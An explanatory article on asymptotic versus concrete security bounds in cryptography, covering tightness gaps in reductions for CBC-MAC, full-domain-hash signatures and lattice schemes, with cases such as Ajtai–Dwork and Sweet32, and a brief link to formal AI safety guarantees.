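# Asymptotic versus concrete bounds in formal AI safety guarantees

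## What is the difference between an asymptotic and a concrete guarantee?

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has some stated property, such as keeping a message secret or staying within set limits of behaviour. An asymptotic guarantee holds once some quantity (the length of a key, the amount of data, the amount of training) is large enough, without specifying how large. A concrete guarantee gives numbers for ε and t such that the system fails with probability at most ε against an opponent or environment with resources t. Most of the vocabulary here comes from cryptographers, who have worked with both kinds since the 1990s and have the longest experience of how they differ.

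### Adversaries, games and reductions

Cryptographers treat the opponent, called the adversary, as an algorithm. They make assumptions about its resources but not its strategy, and they define security using a game. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. *Security Models Notes* (Villar, 2025) gives a very basic game for this setting, in which a challenger generates both keys and gives the adversary the public one, and the adversary wins by working out the secret one. Stronger definitions use games that are easier for the adversary to win. In one of them, the adversary picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, chosen at random, and has to tell which it was. Guessing wins that game half the time, so cryptographers measure the adversary's *advantage*, meaning how much better it does than guessing.

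For almost every practical scheme, the advantage cannot be zero, because an adversary can always try every key and might guess the right one. Security therefore depends on whether any attack that works is computationally feasible. In *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, Rosulek finds this idea in letters that the mathematician John Nash wrote to the US National Security Agency in 1955, which stayed classified until 2012.

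Nobody knows how to prove that such a scheme resists every feasible attack, so the proofs are conditional. They use a reduction, which is a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) describes the reduction as a wrapper, extra code around a program that breaks the scheme that turns it into a program that breaks the underlying problem. The scheme therefore can't be broken unless the underlying problem can be too.

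Villar works through a small example with a finite group, which is a set of N elements with a kind of multiplication, and an element g that generates it. Someone picks secret exponents u and v and publishes g^u and g^v. The first problem is to compute g^(uv). The second, which looks easier, is to decide whether a given W is g^(uv) or a random element. If a program computes g^(uv) with probability p, anyone can use it to decide the second problem by comparing its answer with W. A random W matches with probability only 1/N, so the decider's advantage is at least p − 1/N. Therefore, if deciding is hard, computing is hard too. This reduction loses almost nothing, but many others lose a great deal in time or success probability, and cryptographers call that loss the tightness gap.

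### The asymptotic definition

The asymptotic approach needs a number that can grow, which cryptographers call the security parameter and write as n or λ. It is usually related to the length of the key. Cryptographers must then define which attacks are feasible and which success rates are too small to matter.

A scheme is secure in the asymptotic sense if every polynomial-time adversary has only negligible advantage. An adversary runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the security parameter n. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) defines a function ε(n) as negligible if for every c > 0 there is a K such that ε(n) < n^(−c) for all n ≥ K. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible because it eventually falls below one over any polynomial. The function 1/n^5 also goes to zero, but it is not negligible because it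 stays above 1/n^6 for all n > 1.

These choices are convenient. An adversary that repeats a polynomial-time attack a polynomial number of times is still a polynomial-time adversary, and if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is also negligible. The definition is also the same for any reasonable model of a computer, so a theorist can ignore the hardware.

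The most important part of the definition here is its final condition, "for all n ≥ K", which means *for all sufficiently large n*. K can be any finite number, and it can depend on both the adversary and c.

### The concrete definition and bits of security

In the concrete form, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no adversary running for time at most t breaks it with probability above ε. Purdue University's lecture slides *Computational Security* use the example of t = 2^60 processor cycles, which would take one 4 GHz processor nine years and the fastest supercomputer less than a minute. George Mason University's *Relaxing Security* gives an example with a wider safety margin, a (2^120, 2^(−40))-secure scheme. An adversary performing 2^60 operations every second since the big bang would have gained an advantage of less than one in a trillion against it.

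Many definitions add q, the number of times the adversary gets the real system to respond to an input, called a query. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (2000), in *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code*, stress that q and t should stay separate. A system's designer can often cap the number of queries but can't limit the adversary's computing, which happens offline. The full statement is then that no adversary running in time t and making q queries succeeds with probability above ε.

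A concrete guarantee does not settle whether a scheme is "secure". Rogaway accepts this because the advantage is already a measure of security, and the user of a scheme decides how much time is reasonable and what advantage is insignificant.

In practice, running time and success probability are usually combined into one number. A scheme has s bits of security, as NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term, if breaking it takes roughly 2^s basic operations. Fast attacks with a small chance of success complicate this, so *Bit Security* (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024) gives the usual definition as log2(T/ε), where T is the running time of the best attack and ε is its success probability. An attack of 2^80 steps that works once in 2^48 tries therefore counts the same as one of 2^128 steps that always works, because the adversary can repeat it until it succeeds. This suits tasks such as forging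 a signature, where the adversary can check the result. Tasks where the adversary must tell two things apart have needed subtler definitions. Designers typically ask for at least 128 bits of security against attacks limited by computing power.

Rosulek prices computations at Amazon's cloud rates from October 2018. At those rates, 2^50 clock cycles would cost about as much as a cup of coffee, 2^65 about $130,000, and 2^92 about $20 trillion, the yearly output of the United States. Rosulek compares 2^128 cycles to the effort of a billion human civilizations.

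A key's length in bits can differ from the bits of security it provides. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft guideline for NIST, Barker and Barker (2025) credit the cipher AES with 128 bits of security from a 128-bit key, while RSA, an older public-key system, needs a 3,072-bit key for the same strength and a 15,360-bit key for 256 bits of security. These security strengths are estimates based on known attacks, and a better attack lowers them. Barker and Barker write that advances in codebreaking and the prospect of quantum computers have called into question the use of a single number to express security strength.

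### Where the concrete approach came from

The asymptotic form is older. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali began the tradition of definitions and reductions in 1982, within theoretical computer science, where results about growth rates were normal. Rogaway thinks the asymptotic choice made for clean statements about which kinds of object imply which others, but also pushed people towards complicated and inefficient constructions. Practitioners found the language alien, and they and the theorists went to different conferences.

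They also had a practical complaint. Bellare writes that they need to know how many cycles of computation a scheme can withstand and how long the security parameter must be, which words like "polynomial" and "negligible" describe only loosely.

The case that forced the issue was the block cipher, a function that scrambles a fixed-size block of data under a secret key. DES, the most popular one at the time, had a 56-bit key and a 64-bit block. In Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, there is a first-hand account of the difficulty. DES has no security parameter. There is no n to send to infinity, "polynomial time" has no meaning for it, and some constant-time adversary always breaks it. Rogaway and Bellare at first took this to mean that nothing could be proved about anything built from DES. They soon decided that this was wrong,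 and that the way out was to drop the limit and simply measure each adversary's advantage. (The constant-time adversary has not gone away. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, object that the set of all algorithms running within a given time is a poor model of the algorithms an attacker can actually carry out.)

With Joe Kilian they applied the idea in 1994 to the CBC-MAC, a method that banks used heavily and that nobody had proved sound. It runs a message through a block cipher block by block and produces a short tag, with which a recipient who shares the key can check where the message came from. For q messages of m blocks each, and a cipher with l-bit blocks, they proved

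advantage against CBC-MAC ≤ advantage against the cipher + q²m² / 2^(l−1),

where the adversary against the cipher makes mq queries and runs for only slightly longer. The first term on the right is a matter of trust in the cipher. The second is the price of the construction, and anyone can compute it. Rogaway's example is a billion messages of one kilobyte with AES, whose blocks have 128 bits. Then q is about 2^30, m is 64, and the second term is 2^72/2^127 = 2^(−55), which a bank can live with.

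DES has 64-bit blocks, so a kilobyte is 128 blocks and the second term of the same formula comes to 2^74/2^63 = 2^11. A probability can never exceed 1, so an upper bound of about two thousand is vacuous. The term reaches 1 after roughly 24 million messages. A tighter proof might lower the bound, but only so far, because Bart Preneel and Paul van Oorschot found an attack that works after about 2^(l/2) messages, or some four billion for DES. A theorem that the CBC-MAC is secure whenever its cipher is secure would have covered both DES and AES without revealing this difference between them.

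Three years later, researchers applied the approach to encryption. The full version of that work, *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000), compares three standard ways of encrypting long messages with a block cipher. All three have a security proof, but the bounds for two of them include an extra term that grows with the amount of data encrypted, even if the cipher is perfect. The bound for the third, counter mode, has no such term, so the paper ranks it first. The paper also likens caring only about polynomial-time reductions to caring only whether a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, when most of the study of algorithms begins after that question is answered.

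### Why an asymptotic theorem settles no particular size

Suppose a scheme has an n-bit key, and trying every key takes 2^n steps, while a cleverer attack takes 2^(1000√n). Asymptotically, the second attack is much faster, because √n becomes a vanishing fraction of n. But it is faster only when 1000√n < n, which means n > 1,000,000.

| Key length n | Steps to try every key | Steps for the cleverer attack |
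|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2^128 | about 2^11,314 |
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^16,000 |
| 10,000 | 2^10,000 | 2^100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 |
| 4,000,000 | 2^4,000,000 | 2^2,000,000 |

The size at which the two methods draw level is the crossover point. Below it the asymptotic ranking is backwards, and for keys of any ordinary length the celebrated attack is useless. (Algorithms whose advantage appears only at sizes nobody will ever meet have a name, galactic algorithms.)

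The defender is lucky in this example, but a scheme can also meet the asymptotic definition and be insecure at every key length anyone would use. Suppose we alter a scheme that meets the definition so that it sends the message unencrypted whenever the key is shorter than a million bits. The altered scheme still meets the definition, because for each adversary and each c, we can replace K with the larger of K and 1,000,000, and every inequality holds as before. The theorem "this scheme is secure" is true, yet every copy anyone would deploy sends its messages unencrypted. Since the choice of a million was arbitrary, the theorem implies nothing about security at any single n.

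Nobody would build that scheme on purpose, but the gap can arise without sabotage. Rosulek points out that an algorithm taking n^1000 steps runs in polynomial time, while one taking n^(log log log n) steps does not. With base-2 logarithms, log log log n is at most 3 for every key length n up to 2^256, which is far longer than any key that could physically exist. A scheme that can be broken in n^(log log log n) steps could still be secure against all polynomial-time adversaries, but the attack would take at most n^3 steps at every usable key length, so longer keys would not help.

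Rogaway considers the distinction unimportant in one sense, because an asymptotic proof usually contains a concrete one. With a little experience, a reader can follow the reduction, track how each step affects the bound and write the bound down. That seems right for most proofs by reduction, so these proofs often establish more than their theorems state. But someone has to work out the bound, and it may be disappointing. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway complain that researchers who never looked at the numbers had often produced reductions too inefficient to be of obvious practical use.

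The same choice comes up for AI because much of learning theory describes what happens with unlimited data, computing power or rounds of training, while a developer trains a particular model with limited resources. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses "asymptotic guarantee" for a proof that a training process meets a specification given enough resources, so a developer relying on one still has to find out whether the available resources are enough. Other proposals, including those called guaranteed-safe AI, aim for a stated upper bound on the probability of harm. A developer relying on such a bound has to ask whether it is low enough and whether its assumptions hold for the system in use.

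## How much of a guarantee is lost in a security reduction?

A reduction turns an attacker on a scheme into a solver for the underlying problem. The solver is usually slower than the attacker or succeeds less often, and the guarantee shrinks by the same amount. If the loss is large enough, an attack that takes little computation could break the scheme without contradicting the theorem, even if the underlying problem is as hard as everyone believes.

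### The tightness gap

Suppose an attacker running for time t breaks a scheme with probability ε, and the reduction turns this attacker into a solver that runs for time t′ and succeeds with probability ε′. As in the definition of bits of security, t/ε measures the work per successful attack, and t′/ε′ measures the work per solution. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2016), in *Another Look at Tightness II*, define the tightness gap as the ratio of the two:

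tightness gap = (t′/ε′) / (t/ε) = t′ε / (tε′).

A reduction is tight if this ratio is 1 or not much more. Otherwise the designer has to subtract the gap, in bits, from the security level. If the best way to solve the problem takes 2^128 operations and the gap is 2^40, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes 2^88 operations. It may take 2^128, but the proof does not show that. For a guarantee of 128 bits, the designer needs a problem with 168 bits of security, and therefore longer keys.

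Chatterjee and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone, including the US National Security Agency, will soon perform 2^96 operations to break a protocol. Designers still ask for 128 bits because better attacks on the underlying problem tend to remove several bits of security at a time. Even a modest gap of 2^32 in the reduction uses up that whole 32-bit margin before anyone has improved an attack.

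Some gaps are far larger. Certain signature schemes have a tight proof only against an attacker who must choose which message to forge a signature for before seeing the public key. A standard technique extends the proof to attackers who choose later, by having the solver guess the message in advance. In practice people sign a 256-bit hash, a short fingerprint of the message, so the guess is right with probability 2^(−256) and the gap is 2^256. If the scheme relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number N, a 128-bit guarantee needs 128 + 256 = 384 bits of security from factoring. Chatterjee and colleagues estimate that N would need to be roughly 40,000 bits long instead of 3,072, and add that nobody would seriously recommend deploying that.

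### Full-domain-hash signatures

An RSA public key consists of a modulus N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. Anyone can raise a number x to the power e and take the remainder y after dividing by N. Recovering x from y, called inverting RSA, seems infeasible without a secret exponent d. In the full-domain-hash (FDH) signature scheme, the signer hashes the message to a number y, which can be anything from 0 to N − 1, and publishes x = y^d mod N as the signature. Anyone can check the signature by comparing x^e mod N with the hash of the message.

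Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, worked out how much of the guarantee the security proof for FDH loses. The proof treats the hash function as ideal, so it returns a fresh random number for every new message. The forger can obtain q_hash hashes and q_sig signatures on messages of its choice, and must then produce a valid signature on a message it has not had signed.

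The solver receives a random y and has to find the x for which x^e = y. It runs the forger and plays the parts of both the hash function and the signer. For almost every message, it picks a random r and gives r^e as the hash, so that it already knows the signature, r, if the forger asks for it. For one message, which it picks at random in advance, it gives y as the hash. If the forger happens to forge a signature on that message, the forgery is the x that the solver wants. A forgery on any other message is useless. The solver has to guess one query out of q_hash + q_sig, so the proof gives

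probability of forgery ≤ (q_hash + q_sig) · ε′,

where ε′ is the highest probability with which anyone can invert RSA in a similar time. (The solver needs about one extra RSA computation per query.)

*On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (Coron, 2000) improved this bound without changing the scheme. Coron's solver answers each hash query with r^e (probability p) or y·r^e (probability 1 − p). A forgery on any message whose hash contains y is useful, because dividing it by r gives the root of y. However, the solver cannot sign such a message, so it fails if the forger requests a signature on one. It answers all q_sig signature requests with probability p^(q_sig), and the forgery is then useful with probability 1 − p. The product is largest at p = 1 − 1/(q_sig + 1), where it is about 1/(2.7·q_sig). The forgery bound therefore becomes about 2.7·q_sig·ε′.

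The number of hash queries has disappeared from the bound. This helps because an attacker can compute as many hashes as its computers allow, whereas a signer can refuse to sign more than 2^20 or 2^30 messages. Bellare and Rogaway's example is a forger with 2^60 hashes and 2^30 signatures, which gives these bounds:

| Scheme and proof | Bound if ε′ = 2^(−61) | Bound if ε′ = 2^(−80) |
|---|---|---|
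| FDH, Bellare and Rogaway | about 1/2 | about 2^(−20) |
| FDH, Coron | about 2^(−30) | about 2^(−49) |
| PSS, Bellare and Rogaway | about 2^(−61) | about 2^(−80) |

With ε′ = 2^(−80), Coron's argument lowers the bound from about one in a million to about one in 400 trillion. Both proofs are correct. Zanella Béguelin, Grégoire and colleagues checked them by computer in *Formally Certifying the Security of Digital Signature Schemes*. Since the scheme is the same in both cases, FDH was always more secure than the older argument showed.

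Bellare and Rogaway had changed the scheme instead. In their probabilistic signature scheme, PSS, the signer mixes a fresh random seed into each hash. The solver can then embed y in every hash that the forger computes, and answer signature requests with seeds it picks itself, whose hashes have roots it knows. It no longer has to guess, so the forgery bound stays close to ε′ however many queries the forger makes. By their calculation, FDH with the original proof needs a 3,447-bit modulus to match the guarantee that PSS gives with 1,024 bits, a recommended size at the time. Each signature would take about 38 times as long, because the time for RSA computations grows roughly with the cube of the modulus length.

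### Why some schemes have no tight proof

In 2002 Coron proved that no black-box reduction for FDH can lose much less than a factor of q_sig. A black-box reduction runs the forger without using any knowledge of how it works. The proof relies on each message having only one valid FDH signature. Someone can run the reduction, get a signature from it, rewind it to an earlier state and submit that signature as a forgery. This is indistinguishable from a real forgery, so the reduction inverts RSA even though no forger exists. If the reduction lost much less than q_sig, this would succeed often enough to make inverting RSA easy, contradicting the assumption that it is hard. The proof doesn't apply to PSS because each message has many valid PSS signatures.

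*Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash* shows that the theorem omits a necessary condition. It holds only if people can check that a public key defines a one-to-one function, which they cannot do for RSA keys of practical sizes. The same paper gives a tight proof for FDH from a stronger assumption called Phi-Hiding. This is roughly the assumption that nobody can tell whether a given prime divides (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the secret factors of N. The new proof supports the smaller keys that people use in practice, but only for someone who accepts the stronger assumption, and a designer who compares only tightness gaps would miss that condition.

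Whether a tight proof exists can also depend on details that seem to have little to do with security. Bernstein (2008) discusses Rabin–Williams signatures, which resemble FDH but use square roots modulo N, where a number can have several roots. If the signer makes a fixed but arbitrary choice among the roots of each hash, there is a tight reduction from factoring. If the signer always uses one mathematically distinguished root, Coron's theorem seems to rule out a tight black-box reduction. Bernstein conjectures that breaking the second version is also no easier than factoring, at least for attacks that would work with any hash function. That seems plausible, since Coron's theorem limits what can be proved but does not provide an attack.

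### The reduction behind lattice cryptography

The losses for FDH are small compared with those in lattice cryptography, the leading approach to encryption that quantum computers can't break. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n-dimensional space. Many lattice systems rely on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from linear equations that contain small random errors. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that anyone who can solve random instances of LWE efficiently can also use a quantum computer to solve the hardest instances of a standard lattice problem, which is to find n independent lattice vectors that are close to the shortest possible.

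This kind of theorem appeals to cryptographers because an early system, the Merkle–Hellman knapsack, used a problem whose hardest instances are very hard but generated easy ones. Researchers broke it within a few years. Regev's theorem rules out that mistake asymptotically, where "efficiently" means in polynomial time. Chatterjee and colleagues could not find a statement of the theorem's exact tightness gap, so they calculated one for the parameters Regev had proposed.

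Suppose an algorithm distinguishes LWE samples from random ones using n^c samples, with advantage 1/n^(d₂), for a fraction 1/n^(d₁) of all secrets. The reduction then runs it about n^(11 + c + d₁ + 2d₂) times. Chatterjee and colleagues took n = 1,024, a size used in real implementations, and c = 1. For 128-bit security they allowed for an attacker whose advantage is only n^(−12.8) = 2^(−128), which makes d₁ and d₂ both about 12.8. The exponent is then 50.4, so the gap is 1,024^50.4 = 2^504.

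The fastest quantum algorithm they knew for finding a shortest lattice vector takes about 2^(0.286n) steps, or 2^293 at n = 1,024. Even if an attacker could solve LWE in a single step, the reduction would only produce a lattice algorithm that takes 2^504 steps. That is much slower than the existing algorithm, so it would not contradict the assumption that lattice problems are hard. The bound is therefore vacuous at this size, because it does not exclude any attack.

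Larger lattices can restore the guarantee, because the work required by the lattice algorithm grows much faster with n than the gap does. With the same formula and hardness estimate, a dimension of about 2,260 would be enough for 128 bits, if we ignore hidden constants. Gates (2018) proposed a system whose parameters account for the reduction and are similar in size to those of typical LWE systems.

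Gates's estimate now looks too optimistic. Gärtner (2023), in *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions*, points out that Gates treated the lattice problem as if it required an exact answer, while the reduction finds only approximately shortest vectors, which is much easier. Using a more realistic estimate of that difficulty and a more efficient version of the reduction, Gärtner needs n ≈ 35,800 for 128 bits of security, or n ≈ 29,900 for a modified system. Typical LWE systems use n ≈ 1,000 even when they aim for 256 bits.

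Gärtner's accounting also shows where the loss comes from. An attack with running time t and success probability ε becomes a lattice algorithm whose running time grows with t/ε³, mainly because the solver has to repeat a rarely successful attack many times to get reliable answers. If ε is 2^(−128), t/ε³ is 2^256 times the usual t/ε. But the dimension would have to be about 9,400 even if the reduction took no time. The tightness gap does not include this part of the loss, which arises because the reduction solves an easier problem than the one people would like to rely on.

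Designers have mostly not chosen larger parameters to make up for these losses. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they knew of no standardised or deployed protocol whose parameters properly accounted for its tightness gap. They found that most authors disclose a large gap, but that almost none who analyse practically important protocols recommend larger keys, presumably because the protocols would run more slowly. The specification of FrodoKEM, a later system, includes a reduction from a worst-case lattice problem, but according to Gärtner, its designers use the reduction mainly as a qualitative argument and do not analyse which parameters it supports. The systems that Gates and Gärtner parametrised are research designs.

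Some deployed systems can absorb the loss from a reduction, but by accident. HMAC is a common method of authenticating messages with a hash function. In one example by Chatterjee and colleagues, with many users and long messages, its security guarantee loses a total of 80 bits. With the hash function SHA-256 and a 256-bit key, that still leaves 176 bits, as long as guessing the key is the best attack on the function's core. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that people may choose SHA-256 simply because other protocols on the same device need it.

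### What a loose proof is worth

Cryptographers have argued about such proofs for two decades. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes began the dispute in 2004 with *Another look at "provable security"*, which argues that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to the security of public-key systems and frequently produces misleading papers. In their 2019 survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, they grant that proofs make authors more precise and rule out some kinds of attack, so that testers can concentrate on others. They would rather call a proof an "argument", since outsiders hear "proof" as certainty and may stop looking for weaknesses. They worry about errors in proofs, and also about correct proofs with a gap so large that the guarantee is meaningless at practical sizes.

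Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied that their claims were "utterly wrong". Goldreich argued that an attacker looks for behaviour the designer did not foresee, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide, and only a rigorous argument covers strategies nobody has imagined. He added that schemes built on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and proofs.

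Goldreich concedes, though, that polynomial time is a convenient convention and that cryptographic theory could do without it. Explicit resource bounds would be more cumbersome but would show the overhead of each reduction. Goldreich regrets that theorists often disregard this overhead, because it can reflect something worth studying.

In Bellare's practice-oriented view, a loose proof makes a protocol slower, because a weaker reduction requires larger keys. Bellare and Rogaway therefore insist that FDH is not a bad scheme. They rank it above the standard signatures of the time, which had no such proof, and below PSS. This is a sensible way to compare schemes, but it assumes that designers use the larger keys, and the 2016 finding suggests that they rarely do.

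All of them agree that the gap matters and can be measured. They disagree about what to believe about a scheme at a size where its theorem guarantees little or nothing. Koblitz and Menezes are willing to rely on informal arguments, which sometimes favour the scheme. With an ideal hash function, each FDH signature gives the forger a random number and its root, and anyone can make such pairs by choosing the root first. Signatures should therefore not help a forger, and the bound is tight for a forger who asks for none. By an argument of this kind, they concluded that the gap for FDH was no cause for concern. Goldreich rejects such reasoning. He holds that a theorem about one situation does not carry over to another just because the difference looks harmless, and that someone who believes it does should state that belief as a conjecture.

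Defenders of loose proofs often reply that these proofs still rule out structural flaws. Chatterjee and colleagues quote an anonymous referee who called them "powerful qualitative indicators of security", and Gärtner cites a similar claim by Daniele Micciancio and Regev about the lattice reduction. Regev's proof is a good example in favour of this claim. It works only if the random errors in LWE are larger than about 2√n. The condition turned out to matter in 2011, when Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge found a much faster attack on versions whose errors grow more slowly than √n. Anyone who had followed the proof's conditions was safe from this attack, which nobody knew about when Regev published it.

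At any particular size, the reply is much weaker. If no polynomial-time algorithm solves the lattice problem, Regev's theorem rules out polynomial-time attacks on LWE. It does not rule out an attack that takes 2^(n/16) steps, although nobody knows of one. At n = 1,024, such an attack would take 2^64 steps, which would cost about $65,000 at the cloud prices Rosulek used if each step took one clock cycle.

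A link between average and worst cases also guarantees little if the problem itself is weak. Chatterjee and colleagues repeat Bernstein's observation about discrete logarithms (finding u from g^u). In certain finite fields, random instances are provably as hard as the hardest ones, with no loss, yet researchers have completely broken the systems that used those fields. The corresponding groups for large primes lack this property, but well-chosen ones still seemed secure in 2016.

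Another reply is that most gaps correspond to no known attack. This is true of FDH and LWE, but there are exceptions. *Another look at tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2012) showed that a gap in the proof for message authentication with many users matched a real weakness. Krzysztof Pietrzak later found an attack on a close relative of HMAC which shows that the gap in its proof cannot be removed in general. Until someone finds such an attack, we cannot tell whether a gap is dangerous or harmless.

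Confidence that a gap is harmless must therefore come from years of unsuccessful attempts to break the scheme. Designers of LWE systems already rely on this evidence, since they set parameters by estimating how much computation known attacks would take. The evidence can be strong, and it is still growing. The AI company Anthropic found no better attack on lattice systems without special algebraic structure, and a panel of cryptographers counts this in those systems' favour in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). But a scheme with no reduction can gain the same kind of support. NTRU, a lattice system from 1996, has no worst-case reduction, and Gärtner does not consider such reductions a strong reason to prefer typical LWE systems.

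## When have provably secure schemes been insecure at the sizes people used?

Sometimes the years of testing end with an attack. Each scheme below had a correct security proof, or several correct proofs ruling out whole families of attack, but researchers still found it weak at sizes people had proposed or were using.

### The Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem

Miklós Ajtai found the first link between the worst-case and average-case hardness of lattice problems about nine years before Regev's theorem. In 1997 Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork used this idea to build a public-key cryptosystem that encrypts one bit at a time. They proved that anyone who can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, with an advantage of at least one over some polynomial in n, can find the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice where that vector is unique. Unique here means that every other lattice vector up to n^8 times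 as long is parallel to it. The system is therefore secure for random keys if this problem is hard in the worst case.

*Worst-Case Complexity* (1998), based on Ajtai's lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, describes the hardness of the lattice problem as guaranteeing the cryptosystem's security. In the same year, Nguyen and Stern's *Cryptanalysis of the Ajtai-Dwork Cryptosystem* called Ajtai and Dwork's work a masterpiece from a theoretical point of view, then examined the system's security at sizes a computer can handle.

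The public key consists mainly of n³ vectors and takes at least n^5 log n bits to store. At n = 32 that is 20 megabytes, whereas a recommended RSA modulus at the time was 1,024 bits. At this size, each bit of the message also becomes 6,144 bits of ciphertext, so a one-kilobyte message grows to six megabytes.

Nguyen and Stern recovered the private key at n = 8 in about three and a half hours on a workstation with a 170 MHz processor, which was slow even by the standards of a few years later. They did not run the full attack at n = 32. From partial runs, they estimated that its first stage would take less than 100 days on one such machine, or proportionally less on several, and they judged the remaining computations feasible. They concluded that the system was "hardly practical even with marginal security".

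They also proved a partial converse to the Ajtai–Dwork theorem. Anyone who can approximate certain lattice problems to within a factor polynomial in n can distinguish the encryptions. The system is therefore insecure in any dimension where ordinary lattice algorithms work well, and those algorithms had often worked much better than theorists expected.

The theorem's assumption fails at n = 32. A polynomial-time algorithm called LLL always finds a vector at most 2^(n/2) times as long as the shortest one. If 2^(n/2) is no larger than n^8, this vector must be a multiple of the unique shortest vector, so LLL solves the problem that the theorem assumes is hard. This condition holds at n = 32, where the two numbers are 2^16 and 2^40, and continues to hold up to n = 108, where the public key would take up about 12 gigabytes. For any smaller key, the theorem guarantees nothing, even if the reduction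 is perfectly tight.

Cryptographers responded by designing other lattice systems. A decade later, the survey *Lattice-based Cryptography* (2008) described constructions with worst-case proofs and relatively efficient implementations. The LWE systems in the previous section come from this line of work, although their designers chose their sizes based on known attacks rather than the proofs.

### Message authentication with many users

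The usual definition of security for a message authentication code, such as CBC-MAC or HMAC, involves a single secret key. A real network has many users, each with their own key, and an attacker may be content to forge a message from any of them.

A simple proof shows that a scheme secure for one user is secure for N users. As in the first proof for full-domain-hash signatures, the solver has to guess the attacker's target, here one of N users, so the tightness gap is N. This factor may seem to be an artefact of the proof, because the keys are independent and it is hard to see how other users' keys could make any one key weaker.

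In *Another look at tightness*, Chatterjee and colleagues showed that the factor corresponds to a real attack on deterministic schemes, which always give the same tag for the same message and key. An attacker who will accept any of the N users as a victim needs roughly 1/N of the work required to attack a particular user. With 80-bit keys and 2^20 users (about a million), the attacker needs about 2^60 steps instead of 2^80. At the cloud prices Rosulek used, and with one clock cycle per step, this would reduce the cost from about $4 billion to about $4,000. With 128-bit keys, the attacker would still need about 2^108 steps, which is infeasible.

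An attacker who spends 2^60 steps gets one victim out of a million, so each user's risk is still about one in a million, the same as if the attacker had spent 2^60 steps on that user's 80-bit key alone. The network's operator is worse off, because a single forged message from any user may be enough to cause harm. Whether the 80-bit figure is right therefore depends on whose security it is meant to measure, which the one-user definition doesn't specify.

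Chatterjee and colleagues found similar shortfalls in published protocols for authentication across networks and for aggregate authentication codes, which combine many tags into one. They also gave attacks on authenticated-encryption and disk-encryption schemes with many users. They later corrected some inaccuracies in their description and analysis of the first attack but kept the conclusion. A modest increase in key length fixes the problem. A designer who wants 80 bits of security for a million users needs 100-bit keys. Designers could already have worked this out from the proof by subtracting its gap from the security level.

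### 64-bit block ciphers

Sweet32 is the name of an attack from 2016 on ciphers that scramble data in 64-bit blocks. In this case the designers had an explicit bound, and no step in a reduction had to be tracked down. Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, studied CBC encryption, which like the CBC-MAC chains the blocks of a message together. Its security proof gives

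advantage against CBC encryption ≤ advantage against the cipher + q²/2^n

for q blocks of n bits under one key. With 64-bit blocks, the last term reaches 1 at q = 2^32 blocks, which is 32 GiB of data. Beyond that point the bound is vacuous.

The term comes from the birthday paradox. In a room of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday. Among q random 64-bit blocks, the expected number of matching pairs is about q²/2^65, regardless of key length. When two encrypted blocks match, an eavesdropper learns how the two original blocks are related and can work out one if they know the other.

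| Blocks under one key | Data, with 64-bit blocks | Expected matches, 64-bit blocks | Expected matches, 128-bit blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 8 MiB | 2^(−25) | 2^(−89) |
| 2^23 | 64 MiB | 2^(−19) | 2^(−83) |
| 2^32 | 32 GiB | 1/2 | 2^(−65) |
| 2^36.6 | about 785 GB | about 300 | about 2^(−56) |

Counter mode, which Bellare and colleagues had ranked first among the encryption methods they compared, avoids this term only if the cipher behaves like a random function. A real block cipher must be reversible, so it never gives the same output for two different inputs. As Bhargavan and Leurent point out, this gives counter mode the same limit of about 2^(n/2) blocks. In CBC a match reveals something about the data at once, while in counter mode an attacker has to do much more work to recover any of it, so two schemes with nearly the same bound can fail with quite different consequences.

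Cryptographers knew this well before 2016. Rogaway had advised in 2011 that users of 64-bit ciphers should change keys often enough to stay far below 2^32 blocks. David McGrew had analysed how much information such ciphers leak. His work led to new recommendations for the internet protocol IPsec but to few changes in deployed systems. Many practitioners considered the problem theoretical, because an attacker needs to know part of the data already and learns only a few bits per gigabyte.

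64-bit ciphers were still widely used. According to *Sweet32* (2016), the website that accompanies the paper, about 87% of secure web servers supported 3DES, a strengthened form of DES, and 1–2% of secure web connections used it. OpenVPN, a popular program for creating encrypted tunnels between computers, used the 64-bit cipher Blowfish by default. A fast connection could carry 32 GiB in less than an hour.

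The limits in standards and software had little to do with the bound. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, had no limit in version 1.0. Version 1.1 set a limit of 2^78 bytes, which was nearly nine trillion times too high for 3DES. TLS libraries and browsers did not change keys during a connection. OpenVPN changed them every hour in one mode and never in another. Until 2014, the OpenSSL library sorted its strong ciphers by key length, as Bhargavan and Leurent noted in their conference talk. So it listed 3DES, with a 168-bit key, above AES with a 128-bit key.

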